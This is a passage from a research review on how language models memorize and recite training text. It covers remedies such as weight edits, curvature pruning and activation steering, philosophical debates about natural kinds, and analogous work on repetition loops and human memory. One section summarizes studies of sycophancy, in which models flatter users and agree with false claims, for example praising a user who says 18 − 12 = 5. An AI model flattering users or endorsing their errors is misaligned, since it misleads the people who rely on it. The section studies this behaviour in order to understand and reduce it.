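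They conclude that memorization depends mainly on attention in the upper layers. But general damage could also explain why a remedy works in every part of the network. Exact recitation is also much easier to disrupt than a benchmark score, because one wrong token is enough, whereas most of the benchmarks ask for one word or a choice between a few answers.

The benchmarks also consist of prose, while much of what Pythia memorizes is code, so they could miss a loss of coding ability. Because the study did not separate the passages by domain, it cannot show whether the remedy worked equally well in each.

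### Removing the flattest parts of the weights

A second remedy uses curvature, which is how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. The loss on each memorized passage rises sharply in certain directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when averaged over a lot of text, while the directions that most text depends on stay curved. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, therefore removed the flattest parts of OLMo-2's weights.

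They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text and recorded the activations entering each MLP weight matrix and the gradients at its output. They then split the matrix into components, each of which pairs one direction in the gradients with one in the activations:

curvature of component ij = λᵢ × μⱼ

Here λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strongly the gradients and the activations vary along their directions. If the λ values are 3 and 1 and the μ values are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. These add up to 20, so an edit that keeps 60% of the curvature keeps only the first component. In the 7-billion-weight model, the researchers kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25.

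The calculation needs no memorized text, but they used 500 memorized passages from Dolma, a training corpus for OLMo models, to choose the layers and the 60% threshold. They tested the edit on 500 other Dolma passages and 512 historical quotations, none of which they had used to design it. For comparison, they fitted an earlier method, BalancedSubnet, to the first 500 passages. It learns which individual MLP weights to remove so that the loss rises on memorized passages but not on other text.

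| OLMo-2 7B | Dolma passages still recited | Quotations still recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

The curvature edit also worked on memorized text from a second source, but it transferred less well in the model with 1 billion weights, where 27.7% of the quotations survived.

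BalancedSubnet, a remedy found on Dolma text, probably works less well on quotations, but the difference is much smaller than the published results make it look. After the remedy, the model still reproduced 60% of the quotations and 6% of the Dolma passages, but it had to produce only the last 8 tokens of a quotation and 48 tokens of a Dolma passage. If each token independently had a 94% chance of being right, 61% of the quotations and 5% of the Dolma passages would survive, which is very close to the published figures. Length may not be the whole explanation, since BalancedSubnet's output differed from the original by 86% on Dolma and 18% on quotations. If every token after the first error were wrong, the same 94% chance would give about 69% and 24%, a smaller gap.

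The success of the curvature edit is also weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Merullo and colleagues themselves say that memorized passages depend on different directions, which look flat only on average. An edit that removes all the flat directions could therefore delete thousands of unrelated memories at once.

The edit also harmed some abilities other than recitation. The model kept 95 to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74 to 86% on factual questions without a source and 66 to 74% on mathematics with a lot of arithmetic. In one word problem, it wrote the same steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model therefore used the removed components for recalling facts and calculating as well as for recitation.

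### Training a model not to recite

*ParaPO* (2025) reports that two unlearning methods, used to make a model forget a dataset called BookSum, cut word-for-word reproduction of BookSum to nearly zero but did not reduce recitation of other text. This could mean that the model uses a separate mechanism to recite books. It could equally mean that the training erased the content of BookSum. Checking whether the model still recites books it memorized from outside the dataset would help to distinguish these explanations.

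The method the paper is named after trains a model to prefer paraphrases to passages it has memorized. This reduced recitation in several settings but slightly lowered scores on knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Training on randomly chosen passages worked less well, so the effect depends partly on using memorized text.

That control does not show that different kinds of memorized text share a retrieval mechanism. The training may have added a general tendency to depart from stored wording, which would work whichever mechanism retrieved the text. A remedy that retrains a model can therefore transfer by creating a shared component, even if none existed before.

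### Correcting activations only where needed

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, leave the weights alone and change activations as the model writes. To find where to intervene, they compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the memorized text:

signal = log(probability of the token in the model) − log(its probability in the reference)

After "Alice's phone number", both models expect "is", so the signal is near zero. It is high on the digits if only the first model has learned them. From the activations and gradients at such positions, the researchers calculate a direction u that detects them and a direction v that changes the prediction. In the method's basic form, the correction to an activation h is

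h′ = h − β(u · h)v, applied only when the size of u · h exceeds a threshold

where β sets the strength. The reference model is no longer needed once u and v are known.

The method cut Pythia-2.8B's exact recitation of Pile passages from 52.9% to 6.9% and raised its perplexity on other text from 21.8 to 28.3. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on eight copies each of documents from three domains, and fitted directions for each domain. The table shows the results at the strongest setting they list.

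| Domain | Recited before | Recited after | Perplexity on control documents, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 91.3% | 2.7% | 1.09 → 20.9 |
| Finance | 93.3% | 5.4% | 1.10 → 22.5 |
| Academia | 91.9% | 9.4% | 1.46 → 3.0 |

These results cover only the domain each set of directions came from. Six more tests would try every other pairing, such as the healthcare directions on finance text, and would address the question directly.

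The perplexity figures are also hard to interpret. A perplexity of 1.09 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 92% on average, which is implausibly high for unfamiliar medical text. The model may have almost memorized the control documents, in which case some of the damage in the last column could be lost memorization.

Other tests show the harm more clearly. In a test on Pythia-2.8B, the correction fired at least once in 97% of memorized passages, but also in 78% of other passages from the Pile, where it changed 5.8% of tokens from right to wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, it fired in every answer, memorized or not. Recitation of training answers fell from 99.7% to 53.8%, but accuracy on new problems also fell by 20.5 points.

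One control is evidence that general damage does not fully explain the method's effect on memorized text, at least in small test models. When the researchers fitted the method to random positions instead of high-signal ones, 18 to 31% of the memorized text survived, compared with none for the proper version, even though perplexity and accuracy were almost the same.

A correction like this can also fail on new text for reasons unrelated to mechanisms. The detector, set to fire at 10% of positions in the Pile, fired at only 3.8% of positions in answers full of numbers. The number of copies also matters. Strong steering cut full extraction of invented customer records from 77% to 1% when each record had three copies, but only from 100% to 84% when each had eight. A remedy could therefore seem domain-specific only because one domain contains more heavily copied text than another.

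### Leaked answers to mathematics problems

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied a different kind of memory, that of benchmark answers. Reinforcement learning can raise Qwen2.5-Math's benchmark scores even when it rewards random or wrong answers. They argue that such training helps the model retrieve answers to problems that had leaked into its original training data.

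One study scaled up or down the activations of ten MLP neurons in a layer, chosen because they were strongly active and tended to promote the tokens of the correct answer. In layer 18, scaling them down lowered accuracy on two leaked benchmarks by 3.8 points, and scaling them up raised it by 4.4. On LiveMathBench, which the study treats as free of leaks, scaling had no systematic effect.

The comparison is useful, but the effect is small. In a sweep of all 28 layers, layer 12 scored highest, and every accuracy was a multiple of 2.5 points, as it would be with 40 questions. In another test, the model solved only about a fifth of the LiveMathBench problems, which makes a loss harder to detect.

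The label "leaked" is uncertain too. Yan and colleagues applied it to questions that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. But in a later test, the original model solved 78% of the MATH-500 questions in this group without that training. Restoring the original MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered the retrained model's accuracy on the group from 98% to 86%. On LiveMathBench, the same kind of change mainly affected questions that the model had answered correctly all along.

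The researchers also built a version that intervenes only when a detector flags a question as leaked. It lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 group from 100% to 85% and left accuracy on LiveMathBench unchanged. The LiveMathBench score could not have changed, because the detector flagged none of its 100 questions. To show that the intervention is harmless, the researchers would have to bypass the detector and apply it to clean questions of similar difficulty.

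Memorized answers differ in kind from memorized passages. A model can calculate the answer "4", and it may write its own solution on the way, so a correct answer is not word-for-word reproduction of training text. Qwen2.5-Math does reproduce text word for word when it completes a leaked question from its first half, which it can often do. The study did not test whether steering the same neurons stops the model from completing the questions, so it is still unknown whether the two abilities share a mechanism.

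### Building a separate store

A model can learn to store memorized text separately if its training encourages this. In Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan's *Memorization Sinks* (2025), 70% of the MLP neurons are active for all text and the rest form a pool. Each training sequence has an identifier that switches on the same subset of the pool every time the sequence recurs. After training, the researchers remove the whole pool.

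The method works because training on other text keeps overwriting what the shared neurons learn about one sequence, but mostly doesn't change the neurons assigned to that sequence. General patterns recur in many sequences, so the shared neurons retain them.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on short children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. Removing the pool raised the loss on the repeated stories to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorized them, while the loss on new stories stayed close to that of an ordinary model. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, removal closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The separation is therefore incomplete, and these tests did not measure whether the models could still recite the repeated stories.

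None of this shows that ordinary training stores memorized text separately, and the same study suggests that it often does not. In normally trained models, two standard removal methods did more harm on memorized natural stories than on memorized random strings of tokens. A remedy's success can therefore depend on how unusual a passage is, though this difference was between natural and random text, not between domains.

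A remedy may harm a model's performance on ordinary text even when it removes only neurons that learned from memorized text, so damage to other abilities does not prove that storage is mixed, either. In an experiment with a simpler design, repeated text could change only one set of neurons and all other text could change only the rest. Removing the first set still made the model worse at new stories, because the remaining neurons had learned to rely on its output.

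### Which studies ran the control

None of these studies fully ran the control described above, although several ran part of it.

| Study | Memorized text from a source not used for fitting | New text from the same source | New text matched for predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menta and colleagues | No fitting, and no results by source | No, only benchmarks and other text | No |
| Merullo and colleagues | Yes, historical quotations | No, only benchmarks and other text | No |
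| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes, Pile passages and mathematics problems | No |
| Yan and colleagues | No | Yes, problems the model already solved | No |
| Ghosal and colleagues | No | Yes, new stories | No |

Zhang and colleagues came closest to filling the last column. They checked that their signal did not mistake predictable new text for memorized text, but this tested only the signal, not the correction. Lasy and colleagues ran their removal tests on four domains but included no ordinary text. Eichin and colleagues edited a few Pythia weights and tested the edit only on the memorized passages they had used to choose the weights.

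Memorization sinks could help calibrate such experiments. Ghosal and colleagues suggest assigning the sink neurons by domain or topic instead of by sequence. Researchers could train one model with separate pools of these neurons for code and email, and another with a shared pool, then fit the same remedy on code in both models and test it on email. If the remedy transferred equally well in both, its transfer in an ordinary model would be weak evidence that code and email share a mechanism.

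## When should behaviours that look alike be treated as one thing?

Whether to treat similar-looking behaviours as one thing depends on what the grouping is for. Grouping cases by output is enough to check whether a model leaks private text, but stopping the leaks requires grouping them by cause. Studies of memorization usually select passages by output and then draw conclusions about causes.

Researchers have faced the same problem with human memory and with two other behaviours of language models, repetition and sycophancy. In each case they began with one label and found evidence for splitting it into several, though some of that evidence is weaker than it first appears.

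### What an outward test selects

Most studies of memorization choose passages with an exact-match test and then look inside the model for the mechanism. The test guarantees that the outputs match the training text, but the model may have produced them in different ways, just as people with a fever may have different diseases.

Researchers also group other behaviours by how the output looks. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) studied the tendency of language models to get stuck in loops. It counted a text as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, regardless of why the loop began, and collected 1,000 such texts from each model.

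If a sample mixes mechanisms, averaging over it can produce a circuit that fits none of the cases. Suppose half of the memorized passages depend on head A and half on head B, and removing the relevant head changes 60% of a passage's tokens. Every passage also depends on head C, whose removal changes 35%. Over the whole sample, A and B each average 30% and C averages 35%. These averages appear to show a circuit of three roughly equal heads, with C the most important, but each passage uses only two of the heads, and C is the less important of the two.

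Averaging can completely cancel opposite effects. If a head raises the memorized token's logit by 2 in half of the passages and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, and a search based on average effects will leave it out.

The exact-match test can also separate cases that belong together, because the model probably retrieves a passage with one wrong token the same way as one it gets entirely right.

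### One function, many mechanisms

Philosophers of mind have long argued about whether things that do the same job belong in one category. Such a category, defined by what its members do and not by what they are made of, is called a functional kind. The usual example is pain. The thesis described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* holds that pain could be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. On this view, memorization could be a legitimate category even if a model recited code and email in completely different ways.

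*Emergence Unscathed* reconstructs a 1992 argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, which assumes that any causal powers at a higher level can be explained by lower-level properties. Kim concluded that psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds" if different physical properties could realize the same kind, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The name "jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a geologist who tests a hundred pieces of jadeite learns little about how nephrite behaves. If models recite code and email by different mechanisms, experiments on code may likewise reveal little about how they recite email.

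*Emergence Unscathed* rejects Kim's conclusion, which seems too sweeping for memorization because some generalizations depend only on function. For example, if a model recites someone's phone number, strangers can call that person regardless of which attention heads retrieved the digits. Kim's objection is much stronger for claims about how recitation will respond when a researcher changes the network, because the response depends on the parts involved.

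### Do two mechanisms make two kinds?

Neuroscientists often assume that if two separate mechanisms turn out to underlie what seemed to be one kind of thing, there are really two kinds. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, calls this rule "No Dissociable Realization" and asks when it holds. He sets out the standard argument for dividing memory roughly as follows:

1. Damage can disrupt declarative memory, which is memory for facts and events, separately from procedural memory, which is memory for skills.
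2. If damage can disrupt two abilities independently, they have different mechanisms.
3. If they have different mechanisms, they are different kinds of memory.

Craver accepts the conclusion about memory but argues that the rule fails in other cases. A person has two kidneys, and either can fail without the other, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. He also imagines a behaviour that needs two mechanisms working together, where either mechanism alone produces only incomprehensible lurches and hiccups. He suggests that we might not split this behaviour either, even though its mechanisms are separable.

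Both exceptions matter for memorization. Two redundant attention heads that can each retrieve the same passage are like the two kidneys. The compact trigger and widely spread store that Lasy and colleagues propose would be like the mechanisms that depend on each other. If researchers could break the trigger without damaging the store, they would have found two parts of memorization, not two kinds.

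Craver therefore adds that the candidates for splitting should also differ in what triggers them and what role they play, or in how they came about. Declarative and procedural memory meet this condition. People acquire memories of events by living through them and skills by practice, and procedural memory appeared earlier in evolution. For memorized text, the best candidates are passages with many copies and passages with few, since Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia learns them differently. But nobody has shown that the model retrieves them with different mechanisms.

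The rule also fails for entities such as mice, which contain innumerable mechanisms but are still one kind of thing. Craver uses this point against the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who argued that the unified self is an illusion. Ramachandran's evidence included a patient, DF, who could not recognize the shapes of objects by sight but could still put a letter through a slot. In Craver's view, DF's self had many capacities and lost one of them. Procedural and declarative memory, by contrast, are activities, and we explain an activity by identifying the parts relevant to it. If two activities depend on different parts, they have different explanations.

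Reciting is an activity, so the rule should apply to it. The best reply is that the distinction between activities and entities may depend on how one describes the case. A researcher can describe the same network as "reciting", which is an activity, or as having a "memory", which sounds like an entity with many mechanisms inside it. The rule would require a split only under the first description.

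### Where a mechanism ends

In a later paper, *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) questioned whether finding mechanisms can settle such disputes. He was responding to the view that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. *Memory as a cognitive kind* (Pöyhönen, 2015) gives the example of a biological species, whose members resemble each other because they interbreed. If this view is right, scientists can resolve arguments about categories by finding the mechanisms. Craver argues that human convention also plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

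Whether two mechanisms count as the same type depends on how much detail we use to describe them. *In Response to Craver* (2016) quotes Craver's warning that too much detail would "make each particular mechanism a kind unto itself", while too little would hide real differences. Craver draws a mechanism's boundary around whatever is relevant to the thing we want to explain.

Recitation and ordinary prediction both depend on the first-layer head that Eichin and colleagues disabled in Pythia-1B. The head helps explain why the model recites a passage instead of producing gibberish. It may not explain why the model recites the passage instead of paraphrasing it, because the model would probably need the head to paraphrase too. Two researchers could therefore agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether this is a "memorization head".

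The strongest reply is that although our purposes determine which question we ask, the answer depends on the network. For example, convention cannot affect whether a change that stops a model from reciting code also stops it from reciting email, without harming its predictions of new email. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) takes a similar position on mental illness, describing disorders as fuzzy sets, with typical and marginal members, that are still "objectively grounded features of the causal structure of the mind/brain". De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, defends the same approach for diseases in general, whose symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together because of an underlying mechanism.

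The extent to which boundaries are a matter of convention may depend on the system. Pöyhönen points out that boundaries are fairly clear in modular systems, where relatively independent parts interact through narrow channels. Where the parts are intertwined, researchers have to draw the boundaries according to what they want to explain. Memorization is one of these intertwined cases if it is as entangled with ordinary language modelling as Huang and colleagues argue.

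Sorting behaviours by mechanism also risks circularity. Researchers use mechanisms to decide whether two tasks involve the same ability, but they need some idea of the ability to decide which parts count as its mechanism. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, call this a "cycle of kinds" and expect researchers to revise their categories step by step. Memorization researchers have begun to do this. They started with exact matches, found differences in attention and proposed new classes, such as guess and recall, which they can now test with different methods.

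### How psychologists divided human memory

Until the mid-20th century, Pöyhönen writes, researchers considered long-term memory a single phenomenon. That changed with the case of H.M., whose surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to relieve life-threatening seizures. He could still read, write, learn new skills and remember much of his childhood, but he permanently lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events.

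One such patient is not enough to establish two systems, because one task may be harder than the other. If remembering events needs 80% of a single system's capacity and learning a skill needs 30%, losing half the capacity will affect only the memory for events. Psychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs task A but spares task B and another kind does the reverse, since difficulty alone can't explain both results.

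Sequence learning is an example. In the usual task, people respond to signals that follow a hidden repeating order, and they get faster even if they never notice it. *Dissociable neural systems of sequence learning* reviews studies in which amnesic patients with hippocampal damage learned sequences without being aware of them, while patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia, were impaired at this unconscious learning. These results suggested that the hippocampus handles conscious learning and the basal ganglia handle unconscious learning.

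Later studies, however, found that amnesic patients learned more complex sequences less well than healthy people, even when the learning was unconscious. There may still be two systems, but consciousness now looks like a doubtful way to divide them. Memorization researchers could likewise find two real mechanisms and wrongly divide them by domain.

### How one system can look like two

Some psychologists reply that a single memory system can produce the dissociations. *Age effects on explicit and implicit memory* describes a model in which one memory signal drives both recognition (saying whether you have seen an item before) and priming (responding differently to an item because of earlier exposure, without having to remember that exposure). Each task adds its own random noise to the signal, and the noise is usually greater in priming.

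Suppose performance on recognition and priming tasks equals the same signal divided by each task's noise, and ageing reduces the signal from 1 to 0.5. If the noise is 1 for recognition and 4 for priming, recognition falls from 1 to 0.5 and priming from 0.25 to 0.125. The drop in priming is a quarter as large, so researchers running a small study could miss it and conclude that ageing damages one system and spares another.

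This explains why one task can suffer more than the other, but it doesn't explain a double dissociation, because a weaker signal never impairs priming alone. Juola and Plunkett (2022) address that case in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They describe an artificial neural network with one route and one mechanism that still showed apparent double dissociations. Its performance varied along a bell curve, and they argue that the dissociations were the extremes of that curve. If researchers damage a network at random a thousand times, a few versions will do unusually badly on one task and a few others will do unusually badly on the other.

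Chater imagines two mechanisms that overlap almost completely, except for one tiny component that only task A needs and another that only task B needs. Damage to either component would impair the task that needs it and spare the other. The double dissociation would be real, but it would be wrong to infer from it that the mind has two largely separate modules.

Kadlec and van Rooij recommend looking for a stronger pattern, called a reversed association, in which two scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Suppose a model recites 20% of a set of code passages and 20% of a set of emails in one condition, 60% of each in another, and 40% of the code and 80% of the emails in a third. These three results could not all occur if a single quantity controlled both scores and each score always rose or always fell as that quantity increased, so at least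 two things must vary independently.

Psychologists still disagree about whether memory is one system or several, but they have largely stopped treating one striking dissociation as proof of separate systems. Ashby and Ell's *Single Versus Multiple Systems of Learning and Memory* describes similar debates about reasoning, discrimination and category learning.

### How far the comparison with circuits holds

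A circuit transfer test works much like a test for double dissociation. If removing a code circuit stopped a model from reciting code but not email, and removing an email circuit did the reverse, the two abilities would be doubly dissociated. Chater's warning applies here because the circuits might differ in only a few essential edges. Measuring what the shared edges contribute would show whether the difference is large or trivial.

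Unlike researchers who study patients with lesions, those who study language models can damage the same network many times, choose exactly what to damage and then undo the damage. They can also run induction tests, whereas a lesion can only remove something.

But the freedom to choose edges makes Juola and Plunkett's problem worse. A circuit search picks the edges with the largest effects on its sample, and those effects may be large by chance. Only a test on new passages can show whether they are.

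The comparison fails for stored content, because a psychologist can give every patient the same new list of words to learn, whereas a researcher who studies recitation has to use passages that the model has already stored. If the researcher erased the content of some source files, and separately erased the content of some emails, the result would be a perfect double dissociation even if the model retrieved both in the same way. Partial erasures could even produce a reversed association.

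### Identical loops with different causes

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, avoided some of these problems by comparing cases with identical output. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences from the Pile and let it continue under greedy decoding. The model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they built a second prompt that contained only the repeated sequence, written twice, and the model continued it by copying. One such sequence was "The ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes."

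Each pair of prompts therefore led to the same loop, once after ordinary text and once by copying. Mahaut and Franzon compared what happened inside the model in three ways:

| | After ordinary text | After a copied sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the next token | High from the start | Low at first, then rises sharply |
| Attention heads | Many heads support the loop | A few heads support it strongly, and some oppose it |
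| Random sampling, after several repetitions | The model still loops, but with different words | The model mostly keeps the same loop |

Mahaut and Franzon measured each head's contribution by how much its output favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Head 12 in layer 8 supported the loop after ordinary text but opposed it after a copied sequence. Head 2 in layer 10 was active only after a copied sequence. Two other heads supported the loop in both conditions, but after ordinary text they peaked only once the loop had already repeated. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop may begin for one reason and then trigger the copying mechanism as repeated text accumulates.

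The design is good because the outputs are matched, so differences in the wording of the loops can't explain the results. The evidence for separate mechanisms is still incomplete, because the researchers measured which heads favoured the loop but did not remove any. As with phantom specialization, different heads might be doing equivalent work. Part of the difference in confidence also comes from the set-up. The baseline for copying was a single copy of the sequence, which gives the model no reason to repeat it, but the researchers chose the ordinary prompts because they led to loops. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, both conditions relied heavily on the same two heads.

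Researchers can't use this design to compare domains, since code and email are different text by definition. But they could use it on a single passage, by comparing prompts that make the model recall it with prompts that let the model copy it. The mechanism might also change partway through a passage, as it can in a loop. For example, a model might recall the first lines of a memorized list and then continue by following its pattern, in which case a single label for the whole passage would be wrong for some of its tokens.

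### Sycophancy and the limits of a shared label

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, or flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two share a mechanism. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and a model that knows the right answer replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." This reply contains both sycophantic agreement and praise. The researchers compared these with genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true.

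For each behaviour, they calculated a direction in the model's activations and then added it to the residual stream:

direction w = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

steered activation = h + αw

Here h is the original activation and α sets the steering strength. If the behaviours shared a mechanism, steering one should change the others. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B, averaged over layers.

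| Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 points | 0.4 points |

These results separate praise from agreement quite well. The separation was weaker in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9 points.

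The same test gives much weaker evidence about the two forms of agreement. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers steered it towards agreeing with false claims and away from agreeing with true ones. A single mechanism for agreement could produce the same results. Strengthening that mechanism could only increase agreement with false claims, because the model already agreed with all the true ones. Weakening it could only reduce agreement with true claims, because the model agreed with almost none of the false ones.

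In the early layers, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. However, the two behaviours differ in whether the user's claim is true, so the later directions may partly reflect the model's knowledge of the right answer. Steering was still selective, though less so, on a harder set of questions where the model initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers.

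Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole. A direction calculated from examples of several behaviours overlaps with the direction for each one. If two directions are equally long and at right angles, their average has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each. Adding the average changes both behaviours, even though they have nothing in common. A single remedy that reduces several kinds of memorization could work for the same reason.

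The right grouping may even differ between models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two types of sycophancy, giving in on a factual error and adopting a user's opinion. They trained simple classifiers to detect one type from a model's activations and tested them on the other. In Gemma-3-12B, the classifier for factual sycophancy had an AUC of 0.98 on its own type and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had 0.91 on its own type and 0.61 on opinions, not far above chance. The steering directions for the two types were also similar in Gemma (cosine 0.84) but not in Llama (−0.11).

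In Llama, separate directions for the two types reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for one combined direction. Part of this advantage may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one. Still, the comparison shows that the same division can be useful in one model and nearly useless in another. A well-supported grouping of memorized text in Pythia or GPT-Neo might therefore not hold for other model families.

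### Choosing a grouping for a purpose

Pöyhönen argues that research fields can reasonably use different concepts of memory at the same time. Neuroscientists study processes inside one brain. Other researchers study couples who take turns recalling parts of an event until one of them finds the missing detail. These researchers treat the couple as the system that remembers. Each concept helps explain something the other does not.

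Memorized text calls for a similar division of labour:

| Question | Group passages by | Two passages that could belong together |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model reproduce private or copyrighted text? | Output | An email address with hundreds of copies and one with two |
| What change would stop the recitation? | Cause | A software licence and a poem, if the same components retrieve both |
| How did the model come to store the text? | How it learned the text | A source file and a Bible verse that each appeared hundreds of times |

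For a privacy audit, it doesn't matter whether one mechanism or five produced a leaked address. The auditor may also want to examine the whole product, which may include a filter that blocks the address or a search tool that supplies it from elsewhere. Someone designing a change to the weights would ignore the filter and the search tool.

Grouping different mechanisms together does the most harm when people use an audit's categories to judge a remedy. Suppose a model recites 800 passages by one mechanism and 200 by another, and a remedy stops 95% of the larger group but only 10% of the smaller one. It stops 780 of the 1,000 recitations, a respectable 78%. But 180 of the 200 passages in the smaller group remain, and if those contain the personal details, the remedy has barely improved privacy. Further work on the larger group's mechanism could raise the overall figure to 82% at most.

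Splitting too much also causes problems. 17 domains make 136 pairs to compare, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would find about seven differences even if none existed. Researchers might then design separate remedies where one would do, and have none for text from a domain they had not studied. They could also miss what the groups share, because an attention head that helps recite text from every domain would appear in 17 reports as a head for code, a head for email and so on.

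*Splitting Concepts* (2022) argues that human concepts divide into different kinds of mental representation if different, independently processed representations are needed to explain different sets of phenomena. By this standard, a division of memorized text would have to explain something that the single category can't, such as why a remedy fails on certain passages. A difference in the text's source or in which attention heads are active is only a reason to look for such an explanation.

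Researchers can record each passage's source, its number of copies and how predictable it is, then see which of these best predicts the effect of an intervention, instead of choosing one grouping in advance. This takes far more data than using a single label. Four domains, two levels of copying and two levels of predictability make 16 groups, four of them for email. Chen and colleagues list 27 memorized Enron emails for Pythia-12B, an average of fewer than seven for each email group.
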